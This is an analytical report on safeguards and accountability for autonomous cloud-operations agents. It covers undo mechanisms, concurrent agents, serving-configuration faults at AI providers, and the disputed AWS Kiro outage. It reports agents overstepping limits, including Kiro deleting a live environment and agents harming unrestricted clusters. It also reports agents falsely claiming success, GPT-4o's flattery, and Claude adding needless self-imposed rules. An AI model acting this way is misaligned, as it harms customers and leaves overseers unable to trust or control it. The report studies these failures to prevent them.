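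Bindschaedler counted a repair as harmful if it made response times or error rates more than 10 percent worse for over 30 seconds. In a test cluster, agents with unrestricted tools caused harm in 90 percent of 30 incidents. Agents limited to seven reversible actions caused none in 30 incidents, and none in another 50 when a second agent reviewed each plan. In a deliberately pessimistic simulation, the harm rate fell from 77 percent to 24 percent with the seven actions alone, and to 4 percent with the reviewer added. Reversible actions still need checking because, as Bindschaedler notes, they can do damage before anyone reverses them.

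The restriction makes the agent less flexible. Bindschaedler's list has no equivalent of a patch, which can edit almost any setting of a resource and was STRATUS's most common type of write on SREGym. The agents can also be slower than Kubernetes, which restarts some services by itself in about 10 seconds. The same services took 23 seconds with the agents, because the language model needed 13 seconds to plan. Bindschaedler hasn't tested his system against STRATUS, but suggests that the two approaches could work together.

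### When two agents change the same service

An agent can't reliably undo a change if the system has changed again since. For example, agent A might be trying to stop a service from crashing while agent B manages the same service's capacity.

| Time | What happens | Memory per copy | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:30 | Agent A saves the service's state | 4 GB | 8 |
| 02:31 | Agent A raises the memory limit | 6 GB | 8 |
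| 02:33 | Agent B adds four copies to handle a rise in traffic | 6 GB | 12 |
| 02:36 | The crashes continue, so agent A restores the saved state | 4 GB | 8 |

Agent A has restored the old state exactly, and the service is now four copies short. Agent B's trace still shows a successful increase. Restoring only the memory limit would have kept the 12 copies, but 12 copies with 4 GB each might be too few if agent B chose that number because each copy had 6 GB and could handle more conversations.

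STRATUS avoids this problem among its own agents with a lock that lets only one write at a time. The lock doesn't stop an engineer, an autoscaler or another team's agent from making a change. Chen and colleagues list the lack of support for simultaneous writers as a limitation.

CloudWeaver, a system proposed by Li and colleagues, tries to coordinate such work without forcing everyone to take turns. It sits between the agents and the cloud provider and keeps a shared map of resources and their dependencies. When an agent sends a request, CloudWeaver identifies the resources it would affect and locks them before forwarding the request. An agent creating a virtual machine gets an exclusive lock on the new machine and a weaker lock on the subnet that contains it. Other agents can still add machines to the subnet, but they can't delete it.

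CloudWeaver also lets agents reserve limited capacity. If a shared disk has two free connections, two agents can each reserve one and a third has to wait. If an agent's request conflicts with another, the agent gets a report identifying the resource and the purpose of the other operation. In the earlier case of two agents making conflicting changes to a virtual machine, the agent trying to destroy it would learn that the other was replacing it. It could then change its plan instead of retrying, but somebody would still have to decide which change should go ahead.

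Li and colleagues tested CloudWeaver with six operations on Microsoft's Azure. The operations took 33.03 seconds when run one at a time and 18.33 seconds when run in parallel, but Azure rejected one of the parallel operations because two were changing the same network. CloudWeaver completed all six in 25.55 seconds by delaying only the operation that conflicted.

This small test didn't include undo, and CloudWeaver's locks might not prevent the failure in the table. Each lock covers a single operation, so agent A's lock would end once its memory change was complete. Agent B could then add its copies, and agent A's later request to restore the old state could look valid. However, CloudWeaver records who changed each resource and why, so an undo program could check this history for later changes before restoring anything.

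### Does undo make autonomy safe?

An agent will undo a change only if it gets a signal that the change did harm. In the 02:14 example, image 42 gave worse answers while every copy ran normally. STRATUS checks for alerts, failed requests and unhealthy components, so it would probably have kept the image. The image would also have passed ARBITER's check that copies are ready for traffic. The same checks would miss an unnecessary access grant.

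Undo didn't improve the score on ITBench, but Chen and colleagues argue that it still matters there because failed attempts can leave behind faults that trigger no alert. This is a good reason to reverse failed attempts in full. Undo doesn't help with a hidden fault in an attempt that appears to succeed, since STRATUS keeps that attempt's changes.

Agents are also poor judges of their own success. In *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (Li, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), an agent set up 11 applications from their source code. Working alone, it declared success every time, but only four applications passed an outside test. All 11 passed when a separate agent wrote the health checks, though the work took more than twice as long. The experiment involved new applications rather than repairs, but an agent that wrongly believes a repair has worked has no reason to undo it.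 In *Towards an Agent Operating System*, Steinder and Franke (2026) conclude that models can't be relied on to find and fix their own mistakes, so the platform has to provide guarantees.

Even when an agent notices the harm, it needs a complete copy of the earlier state to undo it. STRATUS assumes exact restoration in its proof, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult in practice, particularly for data inside applications and interactions with outside systems. Their example of undo includes a deleted copy of a program. Kubernetes can create another copy with the same settings, but anything held only in the old copy's memory is lost. A faulty repair could also cut off the undo agent's access to the control plane, as a monitoring release did to OpenAI's engineers in 2024.

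Undo can't remove effects that have already reached people outside the system. In the STRATUS example, the severity of 30 doesn't violate the guarantee because the undo agent brings it back to 15 before other agents see the result, but customers would still have experienced it. STRATUS allows up to nine retries, so customers could experience ten failed repairs that all comply with the guarantee.

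Restoring an agent's memory to an earlier checkpoint may lead it to repeat actions it no longer remembers. *Atomix* (2026) points out that returning an agent to a checkpoint doesn't unsend an email or cancel a booking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites research on five agent frameworks in which rollback led to a double payment. In cloud operations, an agent might rent the same expensive machine twice.

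One response is to delay irreversible actions until software has checked the whole task, as Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) do in *Cordon*. This suits an email better than an urgent repair, which has to take effect before anyone can tell whether it worked. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) proposes trying repairs on a copy of the system first. That would spare customers many failed attempts, but a small copy may not reproduce faults that appear only at full scale.

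Making changes easy to undo may also encourage agents to act when they should wait. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) treats whether to act as the main decision, and lets the software gather more evidence, call a person or do nothing. If the agent had done nothing at 02:14, the company would have paid for a few hours of idle capacity.

### Records and production evidence

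Of these systems, ARBITER keeps the most useful record. For each repair it stores the proposed action, the evidence, the approval status, the prior state and the observed effect, which covers much of what a change record needs. The record is stored as an object in the same cluster, so it needs a copy outside the agent's reach, as any log does. Bindschaedler's system logs the start of each plan, every completed action and whether the plan was kept or reversed. The system by Li, Anderson and colleagues saves its repairs and its instructions for future incidents as versions in Git, where engineers can review them.

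STRATUS keeps the commands and earlier states it needs to undo its changes. *POLAR* (2026) criticises this design because reviewers can audit the rollback only after it has run. A company using such a system should also keep records of repairs that the agent reversed. Otherwise, an investigator would find the service in its original state and have no explanation for the errors customers saw in between.

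None of the published tests of STRATUS, ARBITER, Microreboot or CloudWeaver used a live service with real customers. Google's AI Operator works on production incidents, but its results aren't public. The makers of two commercial products, Devin Oncall and Datadog's Scout, have reported scores on SREGym, which is also a benchmark.

A company could need years to show in production that an agent's repairs rarely cause harm. Bindschaedler found no harm in 50 incidents with a reviewing agent, but that result is statistically compatible with a true harm rate of up to 7 percent. By the same method, a company would need about 370 harmless repairs in a row to rule out a rate above 1 percent. At two repairs a week, that would take more than three years, during which the company would probably replace the agent's model several times.

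## What is different about changes to how an AI model is served?

An undo agent reverses a failed repair only when monitoring shows that the repair did harm. In the running example, image 42 changed the model-serving configuration, the settings that determine which model answers a request and how. Monitoring would not have shown the harm, because every copy ran normally while customers got worse answers for nearly seven hours.

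Several AI companies have published accounts of similar faults in their services. None of the companies reported that an agent made any of the changes described below.

### The parts of a serving configuration

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and sampling software picks one. Seven settings affect the result.

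| Setting | What it does | How a bad value can lower quality |
|---|---|---|
| Weights version | Fixes the learned numbers that make up the model | The model reasons or behaves differently |
| Routing | Sends each request to a group of servers | Some requests reach servers set up for other work |
| Context length | Limits how much text the model can take in at once | The model loses the start of a long conversation |
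| Numerical precision | Sets how many bits store each number | Rounding changes which token ranks first |
| Compiler | Translates the model's calculations into instructions for a particular chip | One type of chip returns wrong results |
| Sampling settings | Control how the software picks from the probabilities | Unlikely tokens get through, or the best one is lost |
| System prompt | Adds the operator's instructions before the user's message | The model follows a harmful or badly worded instruction |

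Products built on a model add more settings, such as how long the model reasons before answering and how much of its earlier reasoning is fed back to it, but customers usually see only the model's name.

### Why error monitoring misses bad answers

Ordinary monitoring of a web service counts slow responses and responses with a status code of 500 or above, which means that the server failed. Automatic rollback starts when these counts rise. A wrong answer from a language model normally arrives on time with the code 200, which means success, so neither count changes.

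Some serving faults do raise errors. On 21 February 2026, 80 to 90 percent of requests for AI summaries failed in the European region of Sentry, which makes bug-tracking software. A Google model had become intermittently unavailable there, and Sentry's routing code, which is ordinary automation, responded by blocking every European region, including one where Sentry had reserved capacity. Dubey reports in *Seer fixes Seer* that the service produced more than 40,000 errors. If the same code had sent the requests to a weaker model instead, Sentry might have seen no errors.

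To detect a loss of quality, a company has to test the answers themselves. Suppose a share p₁ of answers to test questions is acceptable before a change, and a share p₂ after it. For the drop to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for telling it apart from chance, the company needs roughly

n = 4[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

questions for each version. A fall from 80 percent to 77 percent takes about 1,500 questions.

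Faults that affect few requests are much harder to find. If a routing error sends 0.8 percent of requests to the wrong servers, and only 40 percent of the answers from those servers are acceptable, the overall rate of acceptable answers falls from 80 percent to 79.68 percent. A test on ordinary traffic would need about 126,000 questions to detect the fault, while a test sent directly to the faulty servers would need about ten. Testing each group of servers and each type of chip separately is therefore much more efficient.

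### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

In August and early September 2025, three overlapping faults made some answers from Anthropic's Claude models worse. The dates and figures below come from Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

| Fault | Start | Requests affected | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, 16% in the worst hour | New routing rules from 4 September, on every platform by 18 September |
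| Stray characters appeared in answers | 25 August | Share not published | Rollback on 2 September |
| Software lost the most probable token | 25 or 26 August | Share not published | Rollbacks on 4 and 12 September, then a more exact method |

The misrouted requests went to servers that Anthropic had prepared for inputs of up to a million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing sent more short requests to these servers. Routing was "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too. About 30 percent of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's platform, the share of misrouted requests never exceeded 0.18 percent, so customers could reasonably have disagreed about whether anything was wrong.

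The stray characters came from a faulty setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. A speed optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context. The answer to a question in English might have included a Thai greeting, and code might have contained an obvious syntax error.

Anthropic had noticed in December 2024 that the most probable token sometimes disappeared from consideration, and had added a workaround. Its models calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits because the chip handles those faster. Probabilities of 0.4010 and 0.4013 both round to about 0.4004 in the 16-bit format, so two tokens could tie in one step but not in another. When the steps ranked tokens differently, the most probable one could be lost.

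In August 2025, Anthropic fixed the precision mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a different bug. The software used a faster, approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and this method returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Turning debugging tools on or off could make the bug appear or disappear. Anthropic switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient. A change record explaining the workaround wouldn't have prevented the problem, because nobody knew about the bug it was hiding.

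Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late August because the first complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback. Its benchmarks missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read, and each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, staff didn't immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. A timeline of complaints and all serving changes, including those engineers consider routine, would have made the connection easier to see.

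Anthropic then developed more sensitive tests and said it would run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

### Faults that passed review in 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic traced a new wave of complaints to three changes in the software around the model. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, covers Claude Code and two related products. Customers who called the model directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

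On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program look frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly worse results but much shorter waits, and Anthropic explained this trade-off to users in the product. Most users kept the new default, but many complained that the tool seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April.

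The second change, on 26 March, was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug caused the software to clear it again on every later turn. Claude kept working, but with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps. The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and Anthropic needed more than a week to confirm the cause.

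On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One of these tests showed a 3 percent drop, and they removed the line on 20 April.

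A record that reads "quality test passed" is of little use unless it names the test. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit. It plans gradual releases and longer trial periods for changes that might reduce intelligence. Fortune (2026) reported that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's response to weeks of complaints.

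Complaints are a useful signal, but they don't prove that a provider has changed anything important. In October 2025, OpenAI investigated a wave of complaints about its coding agent, Codex, even though its main product metrics showed no problem. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found no single large fault. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI removed it. A sampling bug that could make the model switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions. Users had also changed their habits. More sessions ran long enough for Codex to replace the conversation with a summary, and performance fell with each summary in a session.

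The Codex team improved the feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that produced the answer, which is particularly useful for accountability.

### How OpenAI and xAI explained their changes

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The update was the latest of several under the same model name. It combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

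Automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update appeared to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update. If it had relied on user ratings to trigger an automatic rollback, the update might well have stayed in place, since people often approve of flattery. By Sunday, staff had seen enough evidence of a problem to edit the system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

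OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which followed a shorter statement, described the decision to release the update in detail. OpenAI acknowledged that it had put positive test results above its testers' doubts, and called this "the wrong call". It also admitted that it had said too little in its release notes, and promised to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release. It didn't publish the test scores, so outsiders can't judge how strong the case for release looked.

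On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, bypassing the company's review process. xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, add checks on employees' edits, and staff a monitoring team around the clock. It didn't say who had made the change or how that person had avoided review.

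In February, xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin had blamed an employee for a similar unapproved prompt change, which made Grok censor some sources critical of Elon Musk and Donald Trump, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025). Any controls xAI added afterward didn't stop the change in May. A company may guard a system prompt less carefully than its software because the prompt is only text, even though one sentence in it can affect every answer.

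OpenAI explained why it had approved a bad change, which helps people judge its future decisions. xAI explained much less but offered the public a way to check later prompts, which works only if the published prompt matches the one in use. In July, when xAI blamed another set of offensive replies on a line in its prompt, the developer Simon Willison found that the line was missing from the published history. He suggested that xAI update the public copy automatically whenever it deploys a new prompt. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) still credited xAI in November with publishing its prompts regularly, and found no such transparency at Google DeepMind or Meta.

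### When the agent's own model changes

The agent that sent the 02:14 request also runs on a model, probably one that another company serves. If the provider changes that model, the agent keeps the same name, account and access grant, but it may make different decisions. The company using the agent can suspend the agent's pre-approved changes until the new model passes its evaluation, but only if the company knows that the model has changed.

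The model sometimes changes within a single task. Anthropic's newer models include safety classifiers, programs that can decline a request. *Refusals and fallback*, from Anthropic, explains that a refusal arrives with the success code 200 and that customers can have the API retry the request on another model. Benign cybersecurity work can trigger a refusal, so an agent that manages access rights might run into one. If the agent requests Claude Fable 5 but Claude Opus 4.8 answers, a log that copies the model's name from the request instead of the response will be wrong.

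Later requests in the same conversation may go straight to the second model for about an hour, without the usual marker showing a switch. In a streamed answer, one model can finish text that another began. Software can detect all these cases from a response field that lists each model's attempt, but only if the harness saves that field.

Customers haven't always been told clearly when a different model handles their requests. In February 2026, a Codex user noticed that the tool had become slower and felt different, turned on detailed logging, and found that GPT-5.2 was answering instead of GPT-5.3-Codex. The user posted the log entry on the forum Hacker News as *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). This is one person's report, but *Cyber Safety* confirms that OpenAI's safety measures rerouted some requests and that most versions of Codex didn't yet display a message about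 it. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes a message that offers users a faster and possibly less capable model. Nobody sees an on-screen message when an agent works unattended at night, so the harness has to record the message.

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that deliberately weakened its answers to some requests about developing advanced AI. It didn't tell the user when this happened, and even the response wouldn't have revealed the change. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic and disclosed it in a 319-page document. After researchers criticised the restriction, Anthropic apologised and made it visible.

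Users suspected hidden interference again in November. Anthropic denied training Claude to sabotage work and attributed some of the complaints to excessive caution, according to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026). During a long task, Claude can set itself extra rules and keep following them after they stop being useful. If that explanation is right, an agent's behaviour can gradually change during an overnight task even though its configuration stays the same.

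For each action, the agent's record should therefore contain:

- the model named in the response, with its exact version, and any fallback
- the reasoning effort and sampling settings
- a hash of the system prompt and tool descriptions
- the harness version
- the provider's ID for the response.

The harness version matters because of faults like the one in March 2026, when an agent that had waited more than an hour for a person's approval could have resumed with the same model and prompt but without most of its earlier reasoning. The same details help investigators rerun a decision.

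Customers generally can't see the precision, compiler or hardware used to produce an answer. A provider could return a configuration number with each response and keep the details private unless they are needed for an investigation. The Codex team's tracing suggests this is feasible. Until providers do this, a company can send its agent's model a fixed set of test questions every day and record the latest result with each action the agent takes. This would catch large changes but could easily miss a fault that affects one request in a hundred.

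### A minimum serving-change record

A company that serves its own model can record the whole configuration. The table shows an invented record for the 02:14 change, covering only how the model was served.

| Field | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 41, hash 6be1 | 42, hash d90a |
| Model weights | chat-3, hash 27f4 | Unchanged |
| Routing | All requests to one group of servers | Unchanged |
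| Context length | 32,000 tokens | Unchanged |
| Method for shortening long conversations | Remove the oldest messages | Replace the oldest messages with a summary |
| Precision | 16-bit | Unchanged |
| Compiler and hardware | Build 510, one type of chip | Unchanged |
| Sampling | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.99 | Unchanged |
| System prompt | Prompt 18, hash 44c2 | Unchanged |
| Quality test, 300 short conversations | 91% acceptable | 90% acceptable |
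| Quality test, 300 long conversations | 88% acceptable | 61% acceptable |

The temperature controls how random the sampling is, and top-p excludes the least likely tokens. The record should also link to audit entry 7f3a and to the engineer's edit of chat.yaml at 18:30. Without the link to the edit, the agent would appear to have chosen the new image, when it didn't know it was deploying one.

The one-point fall for short conversations could easily be due to chance, but the fall for long ones could not. If long conversations make up 5 percent of traffic, the combined score drops only from about 90.9 percent to 88.6 percent, which a reviewer might accept. The company should therefore set a minimum score for each kind of conversation before it sees the results. It should also record who or what graded the answers, because a different grader can give different scores even when the model is the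 same.

In this example, nobody tested image 42 before it went live, and Dana's colleague ran both tests on a test cluster the next morning. The company should test a new image before release and repeat the test on the live service right after release, because routing and hardware may differ there. An admission check could refuse any image whose hash has no passing test. It would have rejected the whole request at 02:14, including the capacity cut, and the agent would have had to resubmit the cut alone or ask a person about the image.

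## Who answers inside and between companies?

Dana's company can use the serving record and the audit log to establish that an engineer's edit brought in image 42, that an agent deployed it, and that nobody had tested it. Somebody still has to explain this to customers, pay for the damage and make sure it doesn't happen again. Amazon had a public argument over a similar question in 2026, after an outage that involved its own coding agent.

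### The Cost Explorer outage

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, stopped working in a region of mainland China. The Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with it. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises their account. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a live system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

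In a published rebuttal, Amazon blamed a misconfigured role. It wrote that the same issue could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action.

| Question | Employees, as the Financial Times reported | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| How long did it last? | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| Who chose to delete the environment? | Kiro | No public answer |
| Why was that possible? | AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them | The engineer had broader permissions than expected |
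| Did a second person approve? | No, though AWS would normally require it | It made peer review for production access mandatory afterwards |
| Was AI a cause? | Yes, and the outage was "entirely foreseeable" | No, and AI's involvement was a coincidence |

Both sides agree that Cost Explorer failed, that an AI tool was involved and that someone had too much access. Amazon adds that no customer contacted it about the disruption, which affected one service in one of its 39 regions.

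It isn't publicly known whether the engineer approved the deletion. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation by default, so the engineer may have agreed to this particular plan, or may have switched off the requests beforehand and left Kiro to make the choice alone. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", which suggests the requests were off. AWS wrote an internal report that could contain the answer but never made it public, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

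Employees also said a second incident involved another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. That corrects which business was affected but leaves open what the tool did.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) describes the Cost Explorer case as reported and disputed, but its automatic classification lists AI as the main cause. A researcher who counted incidents by that label would unknowingly take a side in the dispute.

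### Amazon's statement about its retail outages

In March 2026, Amazon issued a similar statement about its shopping website and app, which had had several outages within a week. The Financial Times had linked the outages to AI-written code. Amazon replied that they were unrelated to each other, that none involved AI-written code or AWS, and that only one involved an AI tool. In that one, an engineer, not an agent, made the change, following inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

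Amazon also wrote that the cause in this case was "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let a team's mistake spread further than it should have. This is hard to reconcile with its own description, in which the tool gave the engineer advice based on an old page and the engineer followed it. The tool was therefore at least one of the causes, along with the staff's failure to remove the page and the lack of a limit in the systems.

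Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". According to CNBC, someone deleted the reference before the meeting where staff were due to discuss the outages. Outsiders can't tell whether the deletion corrected a mistake or removed an embarrassing finding. A company can avoid this doubt by keeping every version of a postmortem and recording who changed its findings and why.

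### Is "user error, not AI" a good argument?

Amazon points to a real failure of control. If the role hadn't allowed deletion of the environment, neither Kiro nor a tired engineer could have deleted it. AWS can correct a role directly but can't guarantee what a language model will choose, so permissions are the place to start in preventing a second outage.

The claim that the cause was "not AI" is the weak part of the argument. A common test for a cause is whether the event would have happened without it. The environment would have survived without the excess permissions. If the employees' account is right, it would also have survived if Kiro had chosen a smaller repair. Both factors then pass the test, so identifying the permissions as a cause doesn't rule out Kiro's choice as another.

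Some tools may be much more likely than others to cause an outage like this one, even though any tool could have caused it. Suppose that engineers delete the environment once in 5,000 tasks and an agent once in 500. Over 10,000 tasks run under the faulty role, the engineers would cause two outages and the agent 20. These numbers are invented, and Amazon has published no real ones. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To know whether they were, it would need logs that record whether an agent or an engineer made each change. If Kiro worked with an engineer's own permissions, the log may have contained only the engineer's name.

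AWS's published method for reviewing incidents goes further than its public statement did. AWS's *Why you should develop a correction of error (COE)* recommends asking "why" about five times in a row and, if an answer is human error, asking why the error was possible. Applied to the employees' account, the questions might run as follows:

1. Why did Cost Explorer fail? Kiro had deleted its environment.
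2. Why did Kiro delete it? It judged that recreating the environment was the best repair.
3. Why was it able to? The role allowed more than AWS intended.
4. Why did nobody stop it? The engineers didn't need a second person's approval.
5. Why didn't they? Amazon hasn't explained this publicly.

Amazon's statement focuses on the third answer. The second calls for separate questions about what Kiro had read, what its instructions were, and whether it had any way of knowing that customers were using the environment.

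The Decoder argues that Amazon's new safeguards seem inconsistent with its claim of user error. This argument is weaker than it seems, because companies often add checks after a person's mistake. AWS's *REL12-BP02 Perform post-incident analysis* warns customers against identifying human error without adding training or automation to prevent it. Amazon introduced staff training and peer review, but it hasn't explained whether peers review each change or only each grant of access. Reviewing each change would guard against bad choices by agents as well as engineers.

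### Blameless postmortems

AWS tells its customers that a correction of error is not a process for finding someone to blame. Many technology companies follow the same principle, known as the blameless postmortem. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of Google's book on site reliability, describes a review that looks for the causes of an incident without condemning any person or team. The review assumes that everyone meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. The practice came from healthcare and aviation.

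Companies have a practical reason not to punish engineers for mistakes. Kitchen Soap's *Learning from Failure at Etsy*, first published by the online marketplace Etsy, says that when engineers are punished, they stop giving details, managers know less about how the work is really done, and the conditions for the next failure stay hidden. Without punishment, an engineer can explain what they did, what they expected and what they had assumed.

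People still have responsibilities under this approach. At Etsy, engineers who contributed to a failure help design the remedy and teach colleagues how to avoid the same mistake. AWS wants every follow-up task to have a priority, a due date and a responsible person.

An incident at Google, caused by ordinary automation, illustrates the difference. Engineers were retiring one rack of machines that stored copies of popular content outside Google's own data centres. The process failed partway, so they ran it again. This time the list of machines to erase was empty, and a bug made the software treat an empty list as no limit. Within minutes it had erased the disks of every such machine worldwide. Reinstalling them took two days, but Google had enough spare capacity that few users noticed.

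A second chapter, also called *Postmortem Culture*, compares a bad postmortem of this incident with a good one. The bad version blames named engineers, lists four owners and proposes to make humans less error-prone. The good version blames nobody and gives every task an owner and a tracking number. Google credits those tasks with greatly reducing the damage from a similar incident three years later. This is one company's account of its own success, but it explains why assigning someone to the repair can matter more than finding a culprit.

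Some practitioners think software companies have taken blameless post-mortems too far. Stay SaaSy's *Blameful Post-Mortems* argues that software incidents are more frequent and less severe than accidents in aviation or healthcare, so reviewing them is part of ordinary accountability. If nobody ever says whose fault something was, people may not learn from it. This objection is fair when one person is repeatedly careless, but a manager can deal with that separately and use the review to find out what happened.

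The people around an agent still need protection from punishment, even though the agent doesn't. The agent also can't own a follow-up task. Investigators might learn from a trace why Kiro chose deletion as a repair, but they need a person to explain why the role allowed the deletion.

### Moral crumple zones

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can take the blame for automated systems they barely control. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

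One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level, and their other indicators suggested there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make mistakes, but designers had decided what information the operators could see, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

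In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. They raised the nose when they needed to lower it. The angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. All 228 people on board died. News reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the part on other aircraft.

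Elish distinguishes this from ordinary scapegoating because it follows from how the system is set up. An autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed. Kiro's default setting can have a similar effect. If an agent counts as working properly whenever it asks for permission, any harmful change counts as an error by whoever approved it or turned off the permission requests.

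Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press and the courts focused blame on its manufacturer. The technicians couldn't have known that the machine was malfunctioning, and investigators had spent months on the cause before the public heard about the problem. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely right after a highly publicised accident. She chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how common the pattern is, and they concern public perceptions more than legal liability.

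The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why supervising automation is so difficult. Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, which is usually the hardest part. People's skills then fade without practice. They also can't stay attentive to a display on which little happens for much more than half an hour, and asking them to write down the readings doesn't help, because they can copy numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than its staff, Bainbridge calls it "an impossible task" for the staff to check those decisions as they happen.

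Bainbridge also notes that operators of industrial plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An engineer who wakes at 02:20 to approve an agent's plan has had no such preparation. She suggests letting operators control the process by hand for part of each shift, and having computers make decisions in ways and at a speed that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. In cloud operations, engineers could handle some incidents each month without the agent.

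### Who controlled the permissions?

As in Elish's examples, the Kiro case attracted a lot of publicity, and the company blamed the nearest person and cleared the technology. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026), the cloud consultant Corey Quinn accuses Amazon of sacrificing its engineers' reputations to protect its AI tools. He can't recall AWS ever demanding that a newspaper correct its coverage of a routine outage. This suggests that Amazon cares a great deal about how people see its AI, which is unsurprising since it sells Kiro, but it is not evidence about what caused the outage.

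A good reply on Amazon's side is that people set permissions in advance, usually without time pressure, and can test them, whereas the Air France pilots had less than five minutes and couldn't redesign their controls. Somebody who lets an agent delete a live environment and stops it from asking first can reasonably answer for that decision. Grigorev took that view when he accepted the blame for his deleted database. If "the agent chose it" were always a sufficient excuse, people would have little reason to configure agents carefully.

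The reply applies only to the person who had that control. Amazon said the engineer's permissions were broader than expected. If the engineer didn't expect this either, the team that configured the role had more control than the engineer did, and so did whoever decided that production changes needed no second approval. The term "user error" doesn't distinguish between these people. A fairer public statement would have said that AWS gave a role too much access and let an agent use it unchecked.

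Customers had less reason to care about the distinction, because Amazon built Kiro, operated it and ran the cloud underneath, so the company had to answer to them either way. The argument affects which part of Amazon has to change its practices.

### Owners, sponsors and managers

A company can avoid some of these disputes by naming the people responsible for an agent before anything goes wrong. Microsoft Entra Agent ID has three roles for this.

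| | Owner | Sponsor | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main responsibility | Setup, settings and credentials | The agent's purpose, its access and whether it should still exist | The agent's place in the organisation |
| Who can hold the role | People or programs | People or certain groups | One person |
| Required? | No | Yes, for every agent identity and blueprint | No |
| Can change settings? | Yes | No | No |
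| Can disable the agent? | Yes | Yes | No |

The sponsor is usually a product manager or team leader who knows what the agent is for. Sponsors request access for the agent, justify it, and decide before it expires whether to renew it. During a security incident, they may have to judge whether the agent's behaviour was expected. A manager can request access for an agent's user account but can't modify or delete the agent.

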